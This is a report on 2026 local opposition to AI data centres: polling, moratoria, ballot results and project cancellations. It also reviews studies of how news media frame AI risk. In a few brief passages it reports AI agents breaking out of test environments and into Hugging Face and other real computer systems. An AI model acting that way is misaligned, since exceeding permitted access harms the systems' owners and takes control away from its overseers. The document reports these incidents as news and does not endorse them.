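### Opinion on data centres nearby

In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 65 percent of adults opposed having an AI data centre built in their community and 24 percent supported it. Majorities of Democrats (78 percent) and Republicans (56 percent) were opposed, as were 72 percent of women and 58 percent of men. Even among people with household incomes above $200,000, the group with the most favourable view of AI, 56 percent were opposed.

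The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a similar question in February and March and found only 49 percent opposed, with 21 percent in favour. Most of the gap comes from the answer options. Annenberg let respondents say they neither supported nor opposed new data centres, and 30 percent did. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer, and 11 percent gave no opinion. Among people who took a side, 70 percent were opposed in Annenberg's survey and 73 percent in Quinnipiac's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Quinnipiac also specified an "AI" data centre, while Annenberg left the word out, but this seems to have made little difference.

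By June and July, opposition had risen to 61 percent and support had fallen to 14 percent, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). The whole increase was in strong opposition, which went from 31 to 44 percent. In November, exit polls by NBC News and CBS News both found 76 percent of voters against a data centre in their community. The exit polls aren't directly comparable with the survey, since many adults don't vote in midterm elections, but they make a return to the spring's level of opposition unlikely.

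People object much more to a data centre near their home than to one far away. Lundry cites a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 percent on data centres nationally. In the same poll, 52 percent opposed data centres in New Jersey and 65 percent opposed one in their own town.

### Moratoria

A moratorium halts approvals for a set time, usually so that officials can write rules. By August 2026, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). The law firm McGuireWoods told developers in *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) that more than 100 local governments had enacted bans or restrictions by then.

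Some of these governments acted although they had no local project to stop. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after neighbouring communities were approached about data centres. Superior, Wisconsin, paused data centre construction for a year after Google proposed a $2 billion site in nearby Hermantown, Minnesota. Independence County, Arkansas, imposed a moratorium through 2031 because officials worried about the local water supply. Such pauses can spread quickly, because each town that blocks data centres makes neighbouring towns likelier sites.

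State legislators have been slower. By early March lawmakers in at least 11 states had proposed moratoria, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026), and by August the number was at least 15. Very few of the bills became law. Maine's legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April, according to Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers* (2026).

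New York then became the first state with a moratorium. Its legislature voted on 4 June to stop the state from issuing permits for one year to data centres with a peak demand above 20 megawatts, according to a memo by the North Dakota Legislature (2026). In Texas, Republican Governor Greg Abbott paused new grid connections for data centres pending an audit. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, is a Democrat, so the pauses have come under governors of both parties. Both measures are temporary, and developers can still apply in other states.

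### Ballot measures

The first data centre ballot vote of 2026 was in April in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where voters responded to unwanted construction by making future projects harder to carry out (Krawczyk, 2026, *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026*). Tax incentives for developers there now need voter approval, according to the legislative tracking firm MultiState. By 11 August, voters had decided four local measures and favoured tighter limits each time (Ballotpedia, 2026).

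On 3 November voters in 10 states decided another 47 local measures, by Lundry's count, and chose restriction in 46 of them. Restriction won 73 percent of about 260,000 votes. Trapnell counted 41 measures, with the same single exception. Both counted 21 in Ohio, so the difference must come from other states. Lundry's tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), includes voter-approval rules written to stop a data centre, and nine of its 47 measures did not use the words "data center". Another counter could reasonably leave some of those out.

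The table gives the average vote for restriction by type of measure, from Lundry's analysis.

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to allow data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause (all in Maine) | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a size or power limit, mostly 25 megawatts | 14 | 71% |
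| Rules on process that don't mention data centres | 5 | 51% |
| Condition on tax relief (Perry, Ohio) | 1 | 87% |

In 13 of the measures, a "yes" vote would have allowed a data centre, and "no" won all 13, so voters were not simply approving every measure. Larger places voted much like small ones. In Alhambra, a Californian city of 80,000, 83 percent voted to lock in the city's ban, with some ballots still uncounted when Lundry wrote.

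The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75 percent of 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. Trapnell describes the vote as sparing new developments a layer of red tape. Many voters may have seen it that way too, since the text did not mention data centres.

A record of 46 out of 47 still exaggerates how hostile the whole country is, because measures reach the ballot mainly where opponents are organised enough to collect signatures or where a council already has doubts. In the exit polls, which are a better guide to national opinion, about three-quarters of voters were opposed.

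Opponents in Ohio sought a statewide vote on a constitutional ban on data centres above 25 megawatts. They needed 413,487 valid signatures by 1 July, according to Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Data Center Fight Heads Toward Ballot* (2026). The reported November results include only local measures, so the campaign apparently fell short. European opponents have also begun to coordinate. DCD's *Two days of anti-data center protests planned across Europe* (2026) describes "days of action" planned for after the American vote.

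### How many projects opponents have stopped

Several organisations count the data centre projects that face local opposition. The best known is Data Center Watch, run by the company 10a Labs. The newest figures come from Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) summarises them.

| Period | Source | What it counted | Projects | Size |
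|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Data Center Watch, in Fortune | Blocked or stalled | at least 48 | $156 billion |
| 2025 | Heatmap Pro, in Gizmodo | Cancelled | at least 25 | at least 4.7 gigawatts |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | at least 75 | about $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch, in TechSpot | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Relae, in Johnson and McLaren | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

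Relae leaves out projects that are merely delayed, so the fall from 75 projects to 16 does not mean that opposition collapsed. By Relae's count, cancellations rose from seven in the third quarter of 2025 to 16 a year later. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and stopped four through zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five, according to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). The 11 government decisions are the firmest evidence that opposition stopped projects, because a developer who withdraws may be giving in to residents, or may have lost a customer and be using the opposition as an excuse.

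The drop from 75 to 45 is more meaningful because Data Center Watch produced both figures. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) gives the first, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the second. But fewer disrupted projects could reflect stronger opposition if developers now avoid hostile counties. None of these counts includes projects that developers never applied to build because of a moratorium.

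The dollar totals are much less reliable than the project counts. They add up developers' announced spending, and developers have an interest in announcing large sums. Most of the money can also be in projects that were only delayed, which may still open at full size a year late. In Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, only $18 billion of the total was blocked. A single very large proposal can also dominate a three-month total. The data centre in Saline alone would equal a quarter of Relae's latest total.

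The two organisations' figures are also hard to reconcile, because Relae has a smaller total for a longer period. Data Center Watch's totals for 2025 and the first half of 2026 add up to $354 billion. Johnson gives Relae's total since 2024 as $271 million, which must mean billion, because the last quarter alone came to $64 billion. Double counting may explain part of the difference, since a project could be delayed in one quarter and blocked in the next. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Data Center Watch sells its project-level data instead of publishing it.

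Old totals also remain in use. In August 2026, McGuireWoods wrote that local bans and restrictions had blocked or delayed an estimated $64 billion in projects. That figure matches the one in Data Center Watch's first report, but the organisation had long since published higher totals.

Opponents have slowed the industry in particular places, but not overall. Construction reached a record in the first half of 2026, according to *CBRE* (Vincent, 2026), a summary of the property firm's figures. Only 1.4 percent of capacity in the main markets was vacant, which gave developers a strong reason to keep building. Opponents stopped 4.7 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, about 4 percent of the 106 gigawatts that American data centres may need by 2035, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Local approval has nevertheless joined power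 supply among the main constraints that Vincent lists.

### The case for the projects

Data centres bring investment, construction work and property tax. In the Quinnipiac poll, 77 percent of supporters chose job creation as a reason for their support and 53 percent chose tax revenue. The economic argument is strongest in places like Janesville, where the site's last large employer left in 2008. But a data centre needs far fewer people to run than to build, so most of the jobs are temporary.

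The public's tax gain from data centres depends on what exemptions the government has granted. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax, which the research group Good Jobs First projects will cost nearly $3.3 billion (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). A county can still gain property tax revenue while the state as a whole loses money.

Supporters also appeal to national competition, arguing that if computing power decides who leads in AI, every blocked site could help China a little. President Trump has made a harsher, local version of the argument, saying that communities which refuse data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor" (Uko, 2026, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*). One cancelled project hardly affects the national position, since the developer can usually build elsewhere in the country.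 The competition argument would be stronger against a national moratorium.

Other supporters of data centres accept that residents have a point. Lindsey Short of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association opposed the statewide ban but said that "frustration like this does not come out of nowhere". Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania's governor, courted companies such as Amazon and later called on developers to supply their own energy or pay for new power plants, according to the Miami Herald.

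### Whether residents are resisting AI

AFP's *'We're not for sale'* (2026) called the November votes one of the clearest signals of "a groundswell of anger over the AI boom". But most of the evidence favours Lundry's view that the election was about the cost of living, and that data centres were the part of it voters could see and vote against.

Residents mainly talk about electricity bills. A TrueDot survey of 1,952 registered voters in late October found that 23 percent were most worried about higher bills, 15 percent about harm from AI, 15 percent about strain on the grid and 13 percent about water. OpenAI paid for the survey and would presumably prefer a dispute about electricity to one about its products, but bills also came first in independent polls. In the Quinnipiac poll, 72 percent of opponents gave electricity costs as a reason, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. But Quinnipiac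 read out only those three reasons, so its poll doesn't measure how many opponents also object to AI.

Annenberg's two surveys, which provide a better test, suggest that local opposition to data centres does not come mainly from hostility to AI. Opposition to nearby data centres rose by 12 points in four months, while the share expecting AI to harm the country went from 42 to 39 percent, a change that could be due to chance. Heavy users of AI were also much less likely than non-users to expect harm to the country (29 versus 54 percent), but almost as likely to oppose a data centre in their area (60 versus 64 percent).

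The Stockton poll suggests that some people oppose data centres partly because of AI. Sixty-five percent of New Jersey voters opposed a data centre in their own town, and 40 percent opposed data centres nationally, even though the noise and water use would mostly affect other people. Some of that 40 percent may dislike AI, while others may expect data centres anywhere to raise their electricity bills. Young adults, Democrats and women, who are more negative about AI than other Americans, are also more opposed to local data centres.

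Part of the opposition is also anger at politicians. In the TrueDot survey, 28 percent said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23 percent who cited the data centres themselves. Secret agreements and councils that approve projects their voters reject would cause the same anger over other kinds of development.

Groups such as Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug have made data centres part of a national case against AI companies. This gives them allies in towns where few people would march about superintelligence, but the groups and their local allies want different things. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, a local ban lost majority support when the alternative included safety rules and help for workers. A developer that pays for its own power plant and uses little water would answer the most common local objections, but its data centre could still train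 a model that PauseAI wants nobody to build. A town that blocks the data centre protects its own bills and water, but the developer could train the same model in the next state.

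## How news media frame the dispute

AFP reported the November votes on data centres as a groundswell of anger over the AI boom, while Lundry thought voters were objecting to the cost of living. These accounts frame the same results differently. A frame is the angle of a news story, and it determines what counts as the problem, who is responsible and what the remedy is. The remedy may be to halt development if the problem is AI itself, but a developer can solve the problem of electricity bills by building a power plant.

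### How researchers identify and count frames

Some researchers start with a list of frames and count how often each one occurs, while others derive the frames from a sample of articles. *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) combines the two approaches. Researchers derive their own frames, then sort them into four fixed categories (conceptualisation, newness, user experience and evaluation) so that others can compare results across studies.

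Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, searched 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East for "AI" or "artificial intelligence". They found 48,201 articles from January 2022 to September 2024, but many mentioned AI only in passing or were about Air India. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to filter the articles in four ways, and compared each result with 100 articles that people had labelled. The best filter left 8,924 articles and had an F1 score of 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score falls when a filter keeps irrelevant articles or drops relevant ones.

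Coders then label each article. To check the labels, two people code the same articles separately and compare their answers, but the percentage of matching answers can be misleading. Suppose two careless coders each label 5 percent of articles "superintelligence" at random. They will agree about 90 percent of the time, almost always that an article is not about superintelligence. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

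α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

In *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, people coded 2,188 sentences for whether the wording presented a language model as an agent. Agreement between the coders, measured by alpha, was 0.76 on a scale from about 0 for random labelling to 1 for perfect agreement. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised drawing only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8.

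Many recent studies use language models to do most of the labelling of articles. Piper and Pearman had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini state the moral of each article and reduce it to a few keywords. Human readers found 96 percent of GPT-4o's keywords and 82 percent of Gemini's at least moderately relevant. This test is lenient, because a keyword can be relevant without being the one a reader would have picked. The two models' rankings of the most common keywords overlapped only modestly, so another model might have given somewhat different results.

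### What the studies found

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) has the most detailed count of AI risks in the news. It covers 31,252 articles on AI published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. GPT-4o found at least one harm in 12,385 of them, about 40 percent, and sorted the harms into seven types. The table gives the share of American articles about harms that mentioned each of four types, and an article could mention several.

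| Type of harm | All US outlets | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37.3% | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use | 31.1% | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Extinction and loss of control fall under another type of harm, AI system safety, which appeared in 20.0 percent of the American articles about harms. This type also includes ordinary failures, such as chatbot guardrails that break easily. If harms were as common in American AI news as in the whole sample, at most about 8 percent of that news covered system safety, and a smaller share covered extinction.

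Right-leaning and left-leaning outlets often covered different problems within the same type of harm. On system safety, right-leaning outlets wrote about AI annihilating humankind, while left-leaning outlets wrote about models that don't work reliably. On discrimination, right-leaning outlets complained that Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour, and left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that reject Black applicants and other applicants of colour.

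Fairness is therefore not only a left-wing concern. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, does associate it with left-leaning papers, and competitiveness and national leadership with centre-right ones. However, the review cites a comparison of The New York Times and The Guardian for that contrast, and neither paper is centre-right. The American figures from Allaham and colleagues are more informative, but their right-leaning group contains only about 460 articles. Their study also had to leave out most paywalled articles, so it probably underrepresents some large newspapers.

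Piper and Pearman tested whether North American outlets are especially negative about AI or negative in general by comparing their AI articles with 4,000 others from the same search that were not mainly about AI. In North America, their model rated 33.1 percent of the AI articles as negative, compared with 40.8 percent of the others. In the other three regions, the figures were between 12.8 and 14.7 percent for AI articles and between 14.9 and 24.5 percent for the rest. AI articles were less negative than the comparison articles in every region, and North American coverage was the most negative in both groups. The negative AI stories were mostly about politics, law, media and entertainment, while stories about healthcare, finance and computer chips were more positive.

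Morals of caution were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American AI news than elsewhere, but only 5.0 points more common after Piper and Pearman adjusted for negative tone. This adjustment probably removes some of the caution they wanted to measure, because a warning about AI usually makes an article sound negative. The comparison with other articles avoids this problem.

None of these studies counts superintelligence separately. The closest is *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which ranks existential risks fifth of six categories in news from 27 countries. The academic studies with the most complete data end in autumn 2024, before the Statement on Superintelligence and long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Perceptions of AI* (2026), from Carma, a company that sells media monitoring, has newer data. It uses 6,006 articles from 500 outlets in 45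 markets, published between January and June 2026, just before the summer's incidents. It describes a shift in coverage from AI as a productivity tool to AI as strategic infrastructure.

### Six frames in the coverage of 2026

The six frames below are common in the 2026 coverage of the dispute, though nobody has yet counted how often each occurs.

Some coverage frames AI development as a race with China, in which the main danger is that the United States falls behind. On 2 August, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* said the companies' competing plans would shape "how America competes with China", and called the Chinese model Kimi K3 a "double shock" because it was highly capable and free to download. People on different sides use this frame. Treasury secretary Bessent used it to argue against a pause, and Amodei used it to argue for tighter controls on chips.

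An insider's warning gets its force from who is speaking, because readers can't inspect an unreleased model and have to decide whether to trust someone who has worked on one. Bloomberg's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026), published on 10 September, for example, is about Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

Stories about a popular backlash present the dispute as one between the public and the industry's leaders. On 24 August, Wilkins (2026) wrote in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI* that Americans were exhausted by AI-generated junk and data centres, and that only the executives hadn't noticed. The polls support the general claim, but this frame mostly leaves out the many people who are both worried about AI and pleased with their chatbot.

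Some coverage frames the dispute as one about jobs and fairness, focusing on who gains from AI and who loses. On 23 July, Fortune (2026) contrasted an optimistic Meta advertisement with a year of news about AI displacing workers. Readers who accept this frame might be satisfied with retraining or a share of the profits, neither of which would reduce the risk of extinction.

Mark Zuckerberg often presents AI as progress that fear could hold back. In a manifesto that Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) covered on 10 August, he argued that people had feared being left behind by every transformative advance and that each one had brought wider prosperity. He does accept some caution. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that in September he said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe, but that each company should set its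 own pace.

The last frame treats the alarm itself as the problem. Conservative and left-wing critics can agree that the panic is artificial while disagreeing about what it conceals. In *Big Tech invented AI doomsday to duck real life problems*, a Fox News column of 16 September, Marcus (2026) argued that the warnings distract from social media addiction, algorithmic bias and the law that shields online platforms from liability. Eight days later, in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) made a similar accusation from the left, naming labour, pollution and corporate power as the neglected problems.

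### Two comparisons of headlines

The headline on the Quinnipiac University Poll's September results began with the 73 percent who were concerned about a threat to human survival and ended with the 86 percent who supported independent safety standards. The press release opened with "recent warnings about rogue AI agents" and the race with China. It reported only later, after a section on AI in daily life, that 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous agents.

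Both results are correct, and they are compatible because someone can fear for human survival and still expect the danger to come from people. But the 73 percent figure came directly after the rogue agents in the opening sentence, although that figure also covers threats from people misusing AI. A reader who stopped there could easily conclude that three-quarters of Americans fear an AI uprising. "Americans worry more about people than about rogue AI" would have been an equally accurate headline and drawn attention to controls on who can use AI instead of limits on building it.

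On 18 September, CBS News reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The same day, Futurism published Landymore's article, which described most Americans as "terrified". The two outlets used different polls. Futurism relied on the Politico poll, in which nearly two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.

Most of the contrast came from what each outlet put in its headline. CBS could also have led with fear, since most of its respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Futurism could have led with the 48 percent in Politico's poll who wanted a pause. Landymore did report that figure, and ended by saying that Americans were split on what to do, but the poll had no question about whether anyone was terrified. Anyone who saw only the headlines would have thought that Americans were calm according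 to CBS and panicking according to Futurism.

### The coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation

The Associated Press story on Coxon's resignation, which Fortune ran on 10 September, quoted his posts at length, including his prediction of "superhuman systems that can hack anything". It also quoted Senator Sanders and the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, who had called that week for "cast-iron guarantees" on safety. Coxon didn't respond to the reporters' request for comment, and Anthropic and OpenAI didn't reply immediately, so the story relied on earlier company statements, such as Anthropic's about putting safety before speed.

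The story usefully noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares, that their models had broken out of test environments, and that sceptics see such warnings as a way to make products seem all-powerful. But the reporters didn't name or quote any of those sceptics, or include an outside researcher's assessment of whether the prediction was plausible. They also left out Coxon's view, reported in TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026), that a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities might be necessary.

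TechSpot put Evan Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk under its headline. Further down, it added that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low and was worried about future superintelligence. Without that qualification, readers could think the estimate applied to the chatbots they already use.

Headlines in Bloomberg and Fortune changed Coxon's story. He had written that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over. Bloomberg's headline kept only "AI could kill us all", turning a statement about developers' beliefs into a claim about AI. Fortune's headline referred to what he saw "in 3 years of working at the lab", which implies three years at Anthropic. TechSpot reports that he moved there in July 2026, which would mean he stayed about ten weeks at most, while Bode says four months. On either account, he had spent nearly all his time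 at OpenAI. His description of Anthropic was therefore based on a short stay, though Hubinger, who still works there, publicly said he was right.

Bode also says journalists should have mentioned that Coxon had already made a small fortune, asked for evidence and asked how he voted. Coxon later said on Fox News that President Trump could make a good deal with China. His earnings would have helped readers judge his motives, but his vote is irrelevant to whether Anthropic can control its models. Bode says Coxon believes that software "has gone sentient", but the posts that the Associated Press and TechSpot quoted were about what systems will soon be able to do. A system could break into a computer without being sentient.

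### Does the press amplify doom?

Zuckerberg directed his best-known complaint about talk of doom at other developers, saying he found it surprising that "the discourse from many developing AI is so filled with doom". Platformer also quotes his next sentence, in which he said he couldn't understand why people who expect AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the darkest predictions "complete nonsense", according to The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg launches an AI-optimism campaign, and a jab at the doomers*.

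The Decoder reports that Silicon Valley partly blames traditional media for AI's poor image. Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, accused two of the three main American evening newscasts of echoing "hysterical fears of an AI Apocalypse" in their top story on 14 September. Bonilla writes for NewsBusters, a project of the conservative Media Research Center, and suspects the media of helping AI companies obtain favourable rules.

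The content analyses don't support this complaint for the years up to 2024. About 60 percent of the articles that Allaham and colleagues collected mentioned no harm from AI, and extinction was a small part of the rest. *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three leading American daily newspapers, found a cautious tone but more attention to everyday uses than to speculative futures. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* describes a "techno-capitalist" frame as dominant worldwide.

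The complaint may be fairer for September 2026. These studies don't cover that month, and they give every article the same weight, so a story that leads the evening news counts the same as a short item on a new chatbot. A few days of alarming lead stories could make a much stronger impression than the averages suggest. But the events were newsworthy, since company insiders were publicly warning of extinction weeks after AI agents had broken into real computer systems.

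### Does the press repeat company claims?

The opposite complaint is that journalists repeat companies' claims about their own technology, including that superintelligence is near. Bode thinks the industry persuaded the press to spread "doomsday gibberish" because such talk makes its products seem more powerful. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* discusses favourable coverage more generally and quotes the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who wrote that news organisations promote AI in each boom without looking at what they published during earlier booms.

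This complaint has more support in the research. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 studies and found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" in most of them, according to the Reuters Institute. *Disappointment or hype?* offers a possible explanation. It found that the tone was more positive when developers or vendors were the only people discussing their own tools. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) compared news with Twitter and found that news focused relatively more on components of AI systems, such as smart home devices, and Twitter on issues such as European law.

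Well-known companies also get most of the attention. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* analysed 12,000 articles from 2025 and found that OpenAI received 22 percent of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic 4 percent. Sam Altman received 33 percent of the coverage of AI leaders and Amodei 4 percent. These shares would include critical coverage, such as a story about a lawsuit against OpenAI. Nobody has measured how often journalists report a prediction of superintelligence without asking anyone outside the industry whether it is realistic. The Associated Press did this in its story on Coxon, although it mentioned the sceptics.

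Both complaints can be true of the same article. If a developer says its next system could end humanity and a reporter repeats the claim without checking it, the article both spreads alarm and advertises the system. Quoting a researcher with no stake in the company would answer both complaints and cost a newsroom far less than an investigation.

### What companies spend on advertising and media

AI companies also pay to promote their own framing to the public. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Microsoft spent $382.8 million on traditional television advertisements for AI in 2025, according to data from the tracking firm iSpot reported by Tech Brew (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Eyes 60-Second Super Bowl Ad as AI Competition Heats Up* gives an iSpot figure of $333.6 million for a group that includes Anthropic and Perplexity. It also reports that the same group spent an estimated $426 million on digital advertising,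 more than triple the 2024 figure.

AI brands spent $424 million on advertising in the United States in the first three months of 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier, according to Marketing Brew's *Advertisers have spent $1.3 billion on digital ads touting AI*. Anthropic's spending grew nearly thirteenfold and OpenAI's ninefold.

These totals don't separate spending to shape opinion from spending to attract users. Marketing Brew (2026) says the companies are trying to do both at once, and an advertisement that shows a chatbot planning a family meal may serve both aims. Much less money has gone into advertisements that openly answer critics. Tech Brew reports that Meta spent $6 million on television spots about the jobs that data centres create. Amazon paid for similar ones in Virginia.

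Meta released an advertisement on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It told viewers that "some people" would have them believe AI will leave them behind, and asked them to call Meta's staff optimists and dreamers. Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) describes the advertisement as part of a wider campaign of paid and earned media, meaning advertising and the news coverage Meta hopes to attract. However, Fortune's story about the advertisement opened with the escaped agents and lost jobs.

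On 2 April 2026, OpenAI acquired TBPN, a live talk show about technology and business that had aired for three hours a day since October 2024. OpenAI (2026) described the purpose as "accelerating the global conversation around AI". It did not disclose the price, but Shontell (2026), in *3 reasons OpenAI buying daily tech show TBPN for hundreds of millions*, puts it in the hundreds of millions and suggests that the show could help the company's poor public image.

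OpenAI promised editorial independence to TBPN, the tech talk show it acquired. Altman said he didn't expect the hosts "to go any easier on us", according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026). The terms of the deal make that harder to believe. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Tech Talk Show TBPN in Rare Move Into Media* (2026) notes that the show reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. TheWrap's *OpenAI Acquires Tech Talk Show TBPN in Major Move Into Media* adds that its staff will also help with OpenAI's communications and marketing, and that the show is giving up its advertising business. Without advertising, the hosts will presumably depend on OpenAI for their income. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the show's episodes on OpenAI before and after the sale, which would be a fair test of its independence.

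## Whether news and arguments change minds

Polls alone can't confirm that news coverage changes what readers think, though people who accuse the press of spreading alarm, or of advertising AI, assume that it does. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that concern jumped between 2022 and 2023. AI was also in the news far more in 2023, but ChatGPT could have caused both increases. Editors may also run more stories on subjects that already worry their readers, and worried people may seek out alarming articles.

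In a randomised survey experiment, researchers randomly assign texts to participants. The groups then differ on average only in what they read, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the text caused the difference. The weakness is that participants read what the researchers give them, usually once, while in ordinary life people can skip an article, hear the opposite view from a colleague or see the same warning every day for a month.

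### Extinction headlines and present harms

Critics of the AI safety movement often say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 participants, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

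Each participant saw five headlines with short introductions, all on one theme: existential risk, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the responses. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

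The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines, in points on the rating scale.

| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
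| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The asterisks mark results that remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple testing. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5 percent threshold three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

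Extinction headlines slightly increased how capable people thought AI was of causing a catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale, as it would if about one reader in four moved up one step and nobody else moved. The rating measures what people think AI could do, so it can rise without anyone expecting a catastrophe.

The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. It did not recur in the larger third experiment, so it was probably due to chance. Participants in every group still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

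This is good evidence that a few minutes of reading about extinction does not make people care less about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about whether talk of extinction distracts from those problems in politics, because respondents can rate every danger highly, while newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as human, accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

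### Messages that campaigners have tested

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans from five online panels on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which AI risks would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative. The lead researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk.

The survey used 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Respondents saw four at a time, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. They did this 15 times, so each person saw each message about three times on average. Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second, ahead of weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health. Existential risk came last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

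The method can rank messages but can't show whether any of them changes minds. Respondents had to pick a best and a worst message even if they would act on all 18 or ignore them all, and they didn't have to sign anything. With only three messages per theme, a single line about an AI therapist who made the speaker "doubt what's even real anymore" scored badly enough to pull down the whole mental health theme, which would otherwise have had an average score of zero. A clumsy line could also have lowered the extinction theme's score, but that probably isn't the full explanation, because the theme ranked low in nearly every age group.

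Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the result: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The first fits poorly with the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, in which readers of extinction headlines became slightly more convinced of the danger. The campaigners also argued that years of extinction warnings had failed to mobilise the public. Ten months later, Jacob Coxon's resignation brought PauseAI tens of thousands of sign-ups, although an insider's resignation is a very different kind of message from survey text.

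Experiments on other subjects support the idea that personal relevance matters. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked some participants to write a story about their own lives with help from an AI system. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted the participant's daily life. The researchers randomly assigned the remaining participants to read an expert's story on the same subject or to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

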